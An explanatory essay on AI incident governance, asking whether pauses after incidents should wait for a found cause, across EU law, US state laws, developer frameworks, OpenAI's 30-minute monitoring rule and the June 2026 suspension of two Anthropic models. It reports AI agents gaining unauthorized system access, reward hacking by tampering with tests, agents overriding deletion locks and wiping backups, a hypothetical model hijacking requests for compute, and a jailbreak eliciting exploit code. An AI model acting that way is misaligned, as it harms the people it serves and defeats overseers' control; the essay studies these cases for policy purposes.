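# Should a pause after an AI incident depend on finding its cause?

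## What does it mean to make a pause depend on the cause?

In AI governance, a pause is a temporary halt to a specified activity with a specified model. The activity may be serving the model to customers, using it inside the company that built it, testing it, or training it further. A developer can pause voluntarily, or a government can impose a pause, as one has with two Anthropic models. Pauses usually follow an incident, meaning an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its permitted bounds in a way that could have. Someone then has to decide whether to pause the activity and, later, what the developer must show before restarting it.

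Under a cause-dependent rule, the start, scope or end of the pause depends on what caused the incident. Such a rule is common sense for most machines. It is harder to apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, because their behaviour comes from training rather than written instructions, and because each model runs inside other software that can also go wrong.

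### The model and the system around it

A developer starts with a large network of connected units and adjusts the strength of the connections (the weights) until the network does well on examples (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Pre-training runs through billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio and takes weeks or months. Post-training then makes the resulting model useful. In reinforcement learning, a post-training method that matters especially for incidents, the developer rewards some outputs and penalises others, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely.

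The reward is a stand-in for what the developer wants, and a model can learn to collect it without achieving the intended outcome. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) calls this reward hacking. For example, a developer who rewards a model for code that passes its tests may get a model that tampers with the tests. Nobody programmed that behavior, so the developer can't remove it by finding and deleting a line of code.

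A trained model by itself only turns inputs into outputs. An agent is a model that directs its own work in a loop, planning a step, taking it, observing the result and adjusting until the task is done. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into the model, a harness (the instructions and guardrails the model runs under), tools such as email or a database, and an environment, which determines what files and networks the agent can reach. For testing and training, the environment is often a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what a model can reach. The harness, tools and environment make up the system around the model. Engineers can often change them within hours, whereas changing the model usually means more training. Deployment means making a model available for use, to customers or inside the company that built it.

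A non-model factor is a cause outside the trained model, such as a misconfigured test environment, a faulty instruction, a supplier or a user. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models reached the internet because a third party's test environment was misconfigured. This is a clear non-model factor, but it explains only how the models could get out, not why they acted as they did once there. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude model took unauthorized actions on the live internet after the testers deliberately gave it access. Anthropic later published an assessment of the models' own part in the incidents from its tests. One incident can involve both a non-model factor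 and a fault in the model, so finding the first does not rule out the second.

### What happened, why it happened, and who is at fault

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) treats these three questions, which people tend to ask together, as separate parts of an investigation. In its running example, a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product and then triggers an unauthorized transaction. Those events are what happened. The paper lists five plausible causes: poisoned training data, a corrupted entry in the assistant's document store, malicious instructions hidden in its inputs, a model update, or a weak check on the transaction tool. The firm can read the logs and prompts but cannot inspect the model. The provider can test whether poisoned training data played a part. A regulator with neither kind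 of access has to reason from the outputs. The three parties may reach different conclusions about the same event, with different levels of confidence.

In a similar case in April 2026, a coding agent running Claude deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. Nobody disputes the deletion, but accounts emphasize different causes, all of which could be true. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, blame an instruction that did not limit the agent to the staging copy of the system, where the user meant it to work. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the founder put more weight on the cloud provider's interface, which let one command wipe live data and backups without confirmation, and on access tokens with broad permissions. After the deletion, the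 agent wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying.

Fault is different again because it concerns duties and contracts. A customer may be at fault for handing over an access token with overly broad permissions even when the model also has a dangerous tendency. A pause is meant to prevent the next incident, so it should depend more on why the incident happened than on who was at fault. In practice, the attribution (the public or official statement of what caused an incident) often has to cover both.

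"The cause" of an incident can mean a contributing cause or a root cause. A contributing cause is one of several conditions that together produced the incident. A root cause is the underlying condition whose removal would prevent this incident and others like it. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) trace incidents from system factors, such as training data and design choices, and contextual factors, such as an unclear task or more tool access than the job requires, to what they call cognitive errors, such as overlooking an important input. The cognitive errors are closest to the event, and an investigation can easily stop there. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which is about insuring AI agents, treats aviation as the standard to copy because its investigators look beyond the technical failure to maintenance schedules, training and communication.

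### The four decisions in a pause rule

Any pause rule has to specify what triggers the pause, what it covers, how long it lasts and what ends it. Each of these can depend on the cause of the incident, and a rule that ignores the cause in one of them may depend on it entirely in another.

An automatic pause begins when a stated event occurs, whatever caused it. OpenAI now has something close to this for training and evaluation runs in which its more capable models use tools. If monitoring flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity. Staff have to find out whether the violation happened, but not why.

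A trigger can also depend on a cause implicitly. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the events that different laws require companies to report. The European Union's AI Act mostly counts harm that has already happened. California's SB 53 also covers a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring, if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. These are reporting duties, but a pause rule that used California's wording would require someone to decide on day one that the model had deceived its developer and had not simply malfunctioned.

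Knowing the cause looks most valuable for setting the scope of a pause. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out measures ranging from blocking single users, through limiting tools and autonomy, to withdrawing the model altogether. If one customer's access token granted too many permissions, the pause need cover only that customer. If the harness was faulty, it should cover one product. A tendency acquired in training would justify stopping every product built on the model, its use inside the company, and perhaps sibling models that went through the same training. A pause can also apply to training rather than to a product. OpenAI's two-week pause in 2026, for example, covered reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment.

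A pause can last for a fixed period, such as thirty days with the option to renew, or for as long as the repair is expected to take. The expected repair time depends on the cause, since correcting a permission takes hours and retraining a model takes far longer. The pause ends when the developer meets the resumption test, which sets out what it must show before the activity may restart. A resume-after-fix rule allows restart once a remedy is in place and tested, even if nobody has established the cause, whereas a stop-until-explained rule forbids restart until somebody has established it. Company commitments to pause development tend to take the resume-after-fix form. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one that promises no further development "until such a time as adequate mitigations have been identified", with no duty to explain anything.

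O'Brien and colleagues also imagine an incident in which a language model begins returning answers unrelated to what users asked. Passing a preset limit of 3% of answers marked unsatisfactory triggers a cutoff for all but a few essential customers, without any inquiry into the cause. Staff then find signs of a hack they cannot explain, and they give the unknown cause as one of their reasons for shutting the model down completely. Later tests show that the model itself had been hijacking other users' requests to gain computing power. The company cancels planned training and refuses to roll back to an earlier version until it knows whether earlier versions could do the same. In this story, not knowing the cause is a reason to widen the pause, though companies may be more inclined to treat it as a reason to delay pausing.

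### An invented example: the deleted backups

Suppose a small accounting firm uses a coding agent to move its records to a new server. An employee tells the agent to clear out the old copies so the move can finish. The agent finds that the disk is full and the backup folder has a deletion lock. Its access token covers all of the firm's storage, which lets it switch off the lock and delete every backup the firm has. It then completes the move and reports success.

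By the next morning the developer has three candidate causes. The first is that the job needed access to only one folder, but the token gave access to all of them. The second is that the phrase "old copies" was ambiguous and could have meant either leftovers from an earlier move or the backups. The third is that reinforcement learning, by rewarding finished tasks, may have left the model with a habit of removing obstacles, including locks. The deletion would not count as reward hacking, since the agent did complete the move, but such a habit could form through reward hacking during training, such as switching off a test that keeps failing.

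Research on real agents makes both the instruction and the habit plausible causes. Ji and colleagues ran five combinations of agent and model on 69 routine maintenance tasks, varying only the wording of the instruction, for 2,208 prompts in all. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where the agent acted, depending on the combination, it touched the wrong object, went further than the job required, or both. Vagueness about the target was the main source of wrong-object errors. This finding is as much about models as about instructions, because an agent that is unsure which file to delete can ask. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gave four agents the same harmless request to tidy up, and three of them destroyed an old configuration file. The behaviour recurred across agents and underlying models, which is some reason to look beyond any single harness.

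In the story, the backups would have survived if any one of the three conditions had been absent, so all three are contributing causes. Which of them is the root cause depends on what counts as an incident "like" this one. If that means lost backups, narrower tokens would prevent most of them. If it means models overriding safeguards, the root cause is the model's habit of overriding them, and the token is a detail.

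People also tend to settle on the cause they can do something about. After a Claude Code agent deleted the database behind DataTalks.Club, a course platform, the man using the agent added more backups, daily restore tests and deletion protection. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* notes that none of these measures changed the agent. That is sensible for a customer, since only the developer can retrain the model.

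The activity at stake is letting the agent delete files for customers. Suppose that by day 7 the developer has narrowed the default token's permissions and added a confirmation step before any bulk deletion, and the agent has passed several hundred replays of the job in a sandbox, but by day 60 investigators still cannot say whether the habit exists.

| Rule | Day 1 | Day 7 | Day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
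| Pause only if the model is to blame | No pause, because the token looks like the culprit | Deletion continues during the inquiry | Deletion continues, with blame still unsettled |
| Automatic pause with no rule for ending it | Deletion stops for all customers | Somebody has to decide, without guidance | The same, if nobody has decided |
| Automatic pause, then resume-after-fix | Deletion stops for all customers | Deletion restarts, because the repair has passed its tests | Deletion continues, whatever the inquiry is doing |
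| Automatic pause, then stop-until-explained | Deletion stops for all customers | Deletion remains off | Deletion remains off |

An automatic pause determines only what happens on day 1, so it also needs one of the ending rules. Stop-until-explained then means at least 53 more days of lost service than resume-after-fix. But if the developer announces on day 7 that the token was the cause, and nobody outside the company has enough access to object, the agent would return that same afternoon under either rule. How strict stop-until-explained is in practice depends on who has to accept the explanation, and on what evidence.

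### Why require a cause, and why not

The argument for requiring a cause is that every fix relies on a guess about the cause. The confirmation step in the invented case guards only against bulk deletion. If the model has a habit of removing obstacles, the next obstacle may be a spending limit or a monitoring program, which the confirmation step does not protect. Replaying the old job several hundred times will not show whether the model would remove other obstacles, because that job contains only the original one.

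Ezell and colleagues make a related point about EchoLeak, a flaw through which a malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but to judge whether the fix was adequate and how much risk remained, investigators would need activity logs, the model's reasoning traces and records of what Microsoft had changed. They would need much the same material to find the cause.

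The requirement may, however, prove either impossible to meet or far too easy. Ezell and colleagues point out that when an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering, the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI. The company could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, might together have caused the problem. A fault like that may have no single root cause, so a pause that waited for one might never end. Some of the harm would fall on customers who had done nothing wrong, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries a shutdown could itself lead to loss of life. A developer facing such a pause has a strong incentive to settle on the first explanation that is plausible, external and quick to repair. In the invented case, that explanation is the token. It would even be true, but the agent would return to service with its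 habit, if it has one, unchanged.

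## What do laws and company policies require before a model returns?

Almost none of the rules now in force require anyone to explain an incident before a paused model returns. The European Union's AI Act lets authorities take a model off the market because of the risk it poses. Three US states require developers to report incidents but let the model keep running. The largest developers' policies for holding models back mostly depend on how capable a model is. In June 2026, the US government forced two Anthropic models offline under export law, which was not written with such a case in mind.

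| Rule | Can it order a pause? | Does the cause matter? | What ends the pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Yes, through the national authority that receives the report | For reporting and investigating, but not for withdrawal | No test specific to incidents |
| EU AI Act, Articles 55 and 93 (the most capable general-purpose models) | Yes, at the Commission's request | Not for the request itself | No fixed test, though binding commitments can settle the matter beforehand |
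| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | No, they require reports and published policies | Only in deciding what to report | Nothing to end |
| Developers' safety frameworks | Yes, but the developer decides | No, the trigger is what the model can do | Adequate safeguards |
| OpenAI's 30-minute rule | Yes, for training, testing and some other use | Only whether the alert is false | No published test |
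| US order of 12 June 2026 | Yes, in effect | No | No stated test |

### The European Union

The AI Act has one set of duties for AI systems and another for the models inside them. Article 73 covers incidents involving high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run critical infrastructure. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious damage to property or the environment.

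That definition requires a judgment about cause, since the system must have led to the harm. The deadlines limit how long a company can spend on that judgment. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report as soon as it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, where suspicion of a link is enough, and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. A provider that is still unsure of the cause therefore has to report anyway, though one that is convinced its system played no part may conclude that it has nothing to report.

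After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. To preserve evidence, it must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, but it doesn't need their permission. The wording covers investigations, so it is less clear whether the rule applies to a repair rushed out to stop the harm, even though a repair can destroy the same evidence. A developer can easily repair the model without losing the original by keeping a copy of the old weights. It is much harder to preserve the tools, permissions and outside websites that the model was working with at the time.

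Within seven days of receiving the report, the national authority must take appropriate measures under the EU's general regulation on market surveillance. The regulation provides for withdrawal or recall when a product presents a serious risk that no other measure would remove. The authority judges the risk by the nature of the hazard and how likely it is to occur. Knowing the cause would help the authority estimate that likelihood, but it can order a withdrawal even if the cause is unknown.

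For now, Article 73's reporting duty appears to be in force without a settled set of systems to cover. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including the ones that decide which systems are high-risk. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the new starting dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

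The rules for general-purpose models are further along. They have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, and the Commission began enforcing them a year later. Article 55 covers models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly the most capable ones. Their providers must assess and mitigate such risks, including their sources. They must also report serious incidents and possible corrective measures without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, but the article does not require them to pause a model (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* reproduces the text).

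Article 55 leaves the details to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 2025, which providers can follow to show that they comply. Under the Code, an incident report has to include a root-cause analysis that describes the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. A company that has signed the Code sends a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, updates it at least every four weeks, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Code allows the model to return to service well before the analysis is finished. Before going ahead with a model, a signatory must determine that its systemic risks are acceptable, which it could in principle do while the cause of an incident was still unknown.

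*Article 93* allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it where "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can also request mitigation measures, but only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. Neither kind of request depends on anyone having found a cause. Oddly, the article does not attach the evaluation condition to withdrawal, even though withdrawal is the harsher step.

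Before making a request, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to mitigate the risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This is close to a rule that lets a model return once the problem is fixed, except that the model may never have been paused and the provider may only have promised a fix. A recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* also gives providers the procedural rights that companies have under the market-surveillance regulation, including the rights to be told the exact grounds for a measure and, unless the matter is too urgent, to be heard before it is taken.

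The Omnibus also gave the AI Office exclusive supervision of AI systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). If a high-risk system of this kind causes an incident, the Office can therefore examine both the system and the model. National authorities examining only the system would have found it harder to decide whether the fault lay in the model.

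### California, New York and Illinois

None of the three state laws requires a pause. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A report to the office must include the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. It doesn't have to include a root cause or say whether the developer has stopped using the model.

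New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the reporting period to 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The bill that the legislature first passed, in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law dropped that ban. Illinois's SB 315 follows the California pattern and also takes effect at the beginning of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it will be the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, which begin in 2028.

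These deadlines are long compared with how quickly companies restart. In the invented case of the deleted backups, the developer switched deletion back on at day 7. If a reportable incident followed the same timetable, New York would learn of it before the restart, but California might not until a week after it.

SB 53 has one indirect route to a pause, because a large developer that breaks its own published framework faces a civil penalty. If the framework promises to stop in certain circumstances, the state's attorney general can enforce that promise. The strength of the rule depends on what the company chose to write, and a vague promise is safer for the company to publish.

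### What the developers' frameworks promise

The developers wrote these frameworks mainly to manage dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, rather than to respond to incidents. The frameworks set capability thresholds and list the safeguards a model needs once it reaches one. A model can therefore trigger a pause without having been involved in an incident, and a serious incident doesn't necessarily trigger one if the model is below the thresholds.

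Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. In August 2026, OpenAI applied the Critical level to Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), because OpenAI could not rule out from internal tests that Astra had critical cyber capabilities, it paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements and said it would slow development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI took these steps without first establishing that Astra was over the threshold.

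Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained the clearest promise of the three, committing the company to stop training or deploying a model whose safeguards fell short of the required standard. The third version, of February 2026, commits Anthropic only to consider delaying development if it judges both that the risk of catastrophe is significant and that it is ahead of its competitors. The company reasoned that stopping alone while less careful competitors carried on might make matters worse. Whether Anthropic is ahead does not depend on what went wrong in a particular incident.

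The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on a safety case, a written argument with evidence that a risk has fallen to an acceptable level. Once a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels, an internal governance body reviews the safety case before general release. This version also extended the reviews to some large-scale internal deployments. A safety case could serve well as a test for resuming use after an incident, because a reviewer who knew about the incident would presumably ask why it couldn't happen again. But asking would be up to the reviewer, who works for the company.

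Under the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks, a model can move forward when its safeguards are adequate. Anthropic's framework leaves the company more discretion. None of the three makes a return depend on explaining an incident. This is partly reasonable, because a company can see that a model is too dangerous to release without safeguards, and restrict it, without knowing how it learned to break into computers. The reasoning is weaker after an incident, because safeguards the company had judged adequate have just failed.

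### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's 30-minute rule is triggered by events rather than by a model's capabilities. When an alarm is raised, staff pause the activity unless they can conclusively clear the alarm within 30 minutes. The company added the rule in August 2026, after its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a small piece of text that the model produces) and pass anything worrying to automated investigators. These examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the whole course of the activity. If they find a likely violation, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.

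OpenAI's rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. Suppose a model sends data to an outside address during a training run. After half an hour, the engineers on duty still don't know whether somebody opened that address on purpose for the exercise or the model found a way out of its sandbox. The run would stop under OpenAI's rule, but it would continue under a rule that required a pause only for a confirmed fault in the model.

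Although the rule does not require finding a cause, the cause still matters in practice, because the most convincing way to show that an alert is false is to explain what set it off. In the example, the teams would need to find the person who opened the address or the setting that allowed it, and not knowing the cause would become a reason to stop.

OpenAI requires the monitoring for reinforcement learning and for evaluations that involve tools, in models at least as capable as its Sol model. Since 7 August it has also required it for every use of Astra with tools. It has not extended the rule to the products its customers use. The teams are "expected" to pause, which leaves them some discretion. Their time limit starts at the alert, which OpenAI aims to issue within 30 minutes of the monitoring first detecting something of concern, so a model could run for an hour between the first worrying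 sign and the pause.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run it, and false alarms that the teams can't clear in time will stop legitimate work. These drawbacks are easier to accept in training than in customer service, where a half-hour rule might cut off a hospital because of a faulty detector.

OpenAI has not published a test for ending such a pause. The obvious choice is to reuse the question that started the pause and let work restart once the teams show that the alert was false. OpenAI would still have to decide what they must show if the alert was true. The company says it will revise its Preparedness Framework to bring the new safeguards together, and a restart test would fit there. The pauses after the Hugging Face break-in came before the rule, so how OpenAI restarted work then is a separate matter.

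### The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, neither was available to anyone. Fable 5 was meant for everyone and had classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organizations doing defensive security work.

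The trigger was a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers used prompts that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Nobody has reported an attack that used the technique, so this was an incident only because the model acted outside its permitted bounds in a way that could have caused harm.

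*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic about the finding, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials sent Jassy to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he also told Bessent of concerns about the cyber capabilities of all companies' frontier models. An Anthropic source told Axios for *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the government called at 1 p.m. the next day and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat". A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed shortly after 5 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

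Lutnick's letter required a licence before any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, could have access to the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody, although the letter had not told it to switch them off.

#### The legal basis

The government used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad. An "is informed" letter lets the Commerce Department confidentially tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the two provisions that Lutnick relied on. One covers exports that might serve the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim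 controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

Press accounts of Lutnick's letter to Anthropic seem to disagree about whether it gave a reason. A Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, says Lutnick cited the danger that foreign military intelligence users could obtain the models. A Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), says he gave no basis for the restrictions. Both can be right if Lutnick named a legal ground but no facts to support it. Anthropic also complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

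The essay in *Harvard Law Review* doubts that the law covers this. Giving a foreign national controlled technology inside the United States can count as an export, but only if it involves a "release" of the technology. Someone who questions Fable 5 sees its answers but not the weights or the code. The department might reply that rivals can train their own models on those answers (distillation). But the essay points out that the existing rules do not treat sharing a program's machine-readable form as a release, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. A customer challenged the order in court on 23 June, and the government lifted it a week later.

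#### What the government wanted

Officials described their demand in several ways, and each implies a different test for getting the models back.

The first was to fix the flaw. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), Sacks hoped Fable 5 could return to general release once the company had dealt with the problem. That would be a resume-after-fix rule, and a fairly easy one to meet.

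According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials later insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. Many security experts think that all current models can be jailbroken in some way and that no technical fix is known. That requirement would have kept Fable 5 off indefinitely, along with every competing model if the government had applied it evenly.

An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) gave a third condition, that the model stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Anthropic could do little to meet that condition. It is still sensible if the worry is that a new tool can break into old systems, because the pause gives the government time to repair them.

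Finally, officials told Anthropic that the restrictions would end once the government's security concerns had been addressed, according to people familiar with the talks (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). That condition could mean any of the other three. None of them required Anthropic to explain why the safeguards had failed.

The order's scope did not match the jailbreak either. The flaw was in Fable 5's safeguards, but the order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to get around. Including Mythos 5 makes more sense if officials feared what the underlying model could do and who might get access to it. Herrera and Nolan cite reporting that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 was released, and that officials suspected a South Korean telecommunications company on Anthropic's list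 of Mythos users of having ties to China. The jailbreak may have prompted the order without being the main reason for it.

#### Anthropic's objection

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a legal process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. It argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, and Anthropic thought that probably no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It wrote that applying the government's standard to every developer would stop all deployment of new frontier models.

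Anthropic later tested how much the technique added. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that it tried on the exploit reproduced the demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. This is good evidence that Amazon's examples gave an attacker little that was new, but weaker evidence about what more skilled users could have gotten from Fable 5 with the same method, which is what a security official would worry about. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the model's full cyber abilities (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The government has not published its evidence for that claim, and Anthropic denies that the technique exposed any ability unique to the Mythos class.

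They also disagree about what happened on the day. The official who spoke to Fox Business accused Anthropic of "recklessness" and of not taking the request seriously. In that account, the government first asked Anthropic to act voluntarily and used its legal powers only when that failed. A source close to the company replied that the first call contained no details, only the demand to take Fable 5 down, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. If that is right, the company had 90 minutes to repair a flaw that nobody had described to it.

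#### The customers who lost a defence

Pausing a model that finds software flaws also takes it away from the people who use it to fix them. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that more than a hundred technology and security executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, wrote to the administration asking it to lift the ban. They argued that the ban had taken the best models away from defenders and that no real risk justified it. Anthropic had just opened Mythos to more than 150 additional organizations.

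Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg Government that defenders had limited time to prepare before attackers learned to make full use of frontier AI, and that the restriction shortened that time. Gloster also warned that cutting off foreign nationals would split security teams and slow patching. Customers still had Anthropic's other models, and if those could do what Amazon had demonstrated, as Anthropic maintained, customers lost less on that sort of routine work than the executives suggested. The serious loss would have been in harder work, where Mythos 5 was better than anything else and would also have been most useful to an attacker.

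#### How access returned, and whether there was a test

Mythos 5 came back first, although it had the weaker safeguards. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use it. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the letter cleared more than 100 American institutions, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, and did not mention Fable 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the department had assessed the risk of diversion. Mythos 5 was acceptable because of who would be using it, which fits the legal ground of the order better than it fits the jailbreak.

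Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organizations while Anthropic negotiated with the government over its other partners.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also made Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had tried the safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That judgment covered both the old and new safeguards, so it is hard to argue that the models were unsafe on 12 June and that the classifier had made them safe by 30 June.

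Lutnick's letter of 30 June, which Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) analyses, was based on three commitments from Anthropic: to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. These are promises about future conduct, much like the commitments that can settle a case under Article 93 in Europe.

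In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked on 18 June what criteria would lead the department to withdraw the requirement or restore public access, how long that would take, and who would decide. The original order applied "until further notice". It allowed Anthropic to apply for licences, but licensing each foreign user is impractical for a product with hundreds of millions of them. When the controls ended, Axios reported in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) that it was still unclear which changes had satisfied the department.

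So the order stated no test for resuming access. The government can fairly answer that it had to act within hours on a threat it did not yet understand, and that publishing exact criteria might have told attackers where to look. It also restored general access in 18 days, which is quick for a national security dispute. These are good reasons for stopping access before investigating, but weaker reasons for leaving the company without criteria two weeks later, when officials could have shared them in confidence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* urged the department to publish the nature of the threat and the steps that would resolve it.

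A company that has to show why its safeguards failed will study those safeguards. Without such a test, Anthropic looked for whatever seemed likely to satisfy officials, including a classifier aimed at the one technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic did offer an explanation. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and it believes the jailbreak got into that margin without reaching anything dangerous. It is not known whether the government accepted this explanation, and the models' return did not depend on it.

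Anthropic has since proposed a scale for deciding how urgently to respond to a jailbreak, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale scores each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. None of these criteria requires knowing why the jailbreak works, so a developer could score it within hours. In the proposal, Anthropic commits to begin deploying preliminary mitigations immediately in the most severe cases, but sets no score that would require taking a model offline or allow its return. The government has not set such scores either. In the letter of 30 June, Lutnick reserved the right to impose the licence requirement again if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane's lawyers found no criteria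 for that decision and no provision for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

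## How far can the cause of a trained model's behaviour be found?

After an incident, a developer can usually find out what its model did, and often what triggered it. It is harder to show that the model has a lasting tendency to act that way, and no method yet reliably shows how training produced such a tendency in a frontier model. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI identified several contributing causes, some in its own training, but could not reduce them to one. A rule that makes a model's return depend on an explanation must therefore specify how deep the explanation has to go.

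### Four levels of explanation

Investigators can explain an incident at four levels. The first is the sequence of events, which covers what the model did and what followed. The second is the circumstances that triggered the behaviour, such as an ambiguous instruction or an impossible task. The third is the model's disposition, which is a tendency to act in a certain way across many situations. The fourth is the training origin, which is whatever in training produced that disposition.

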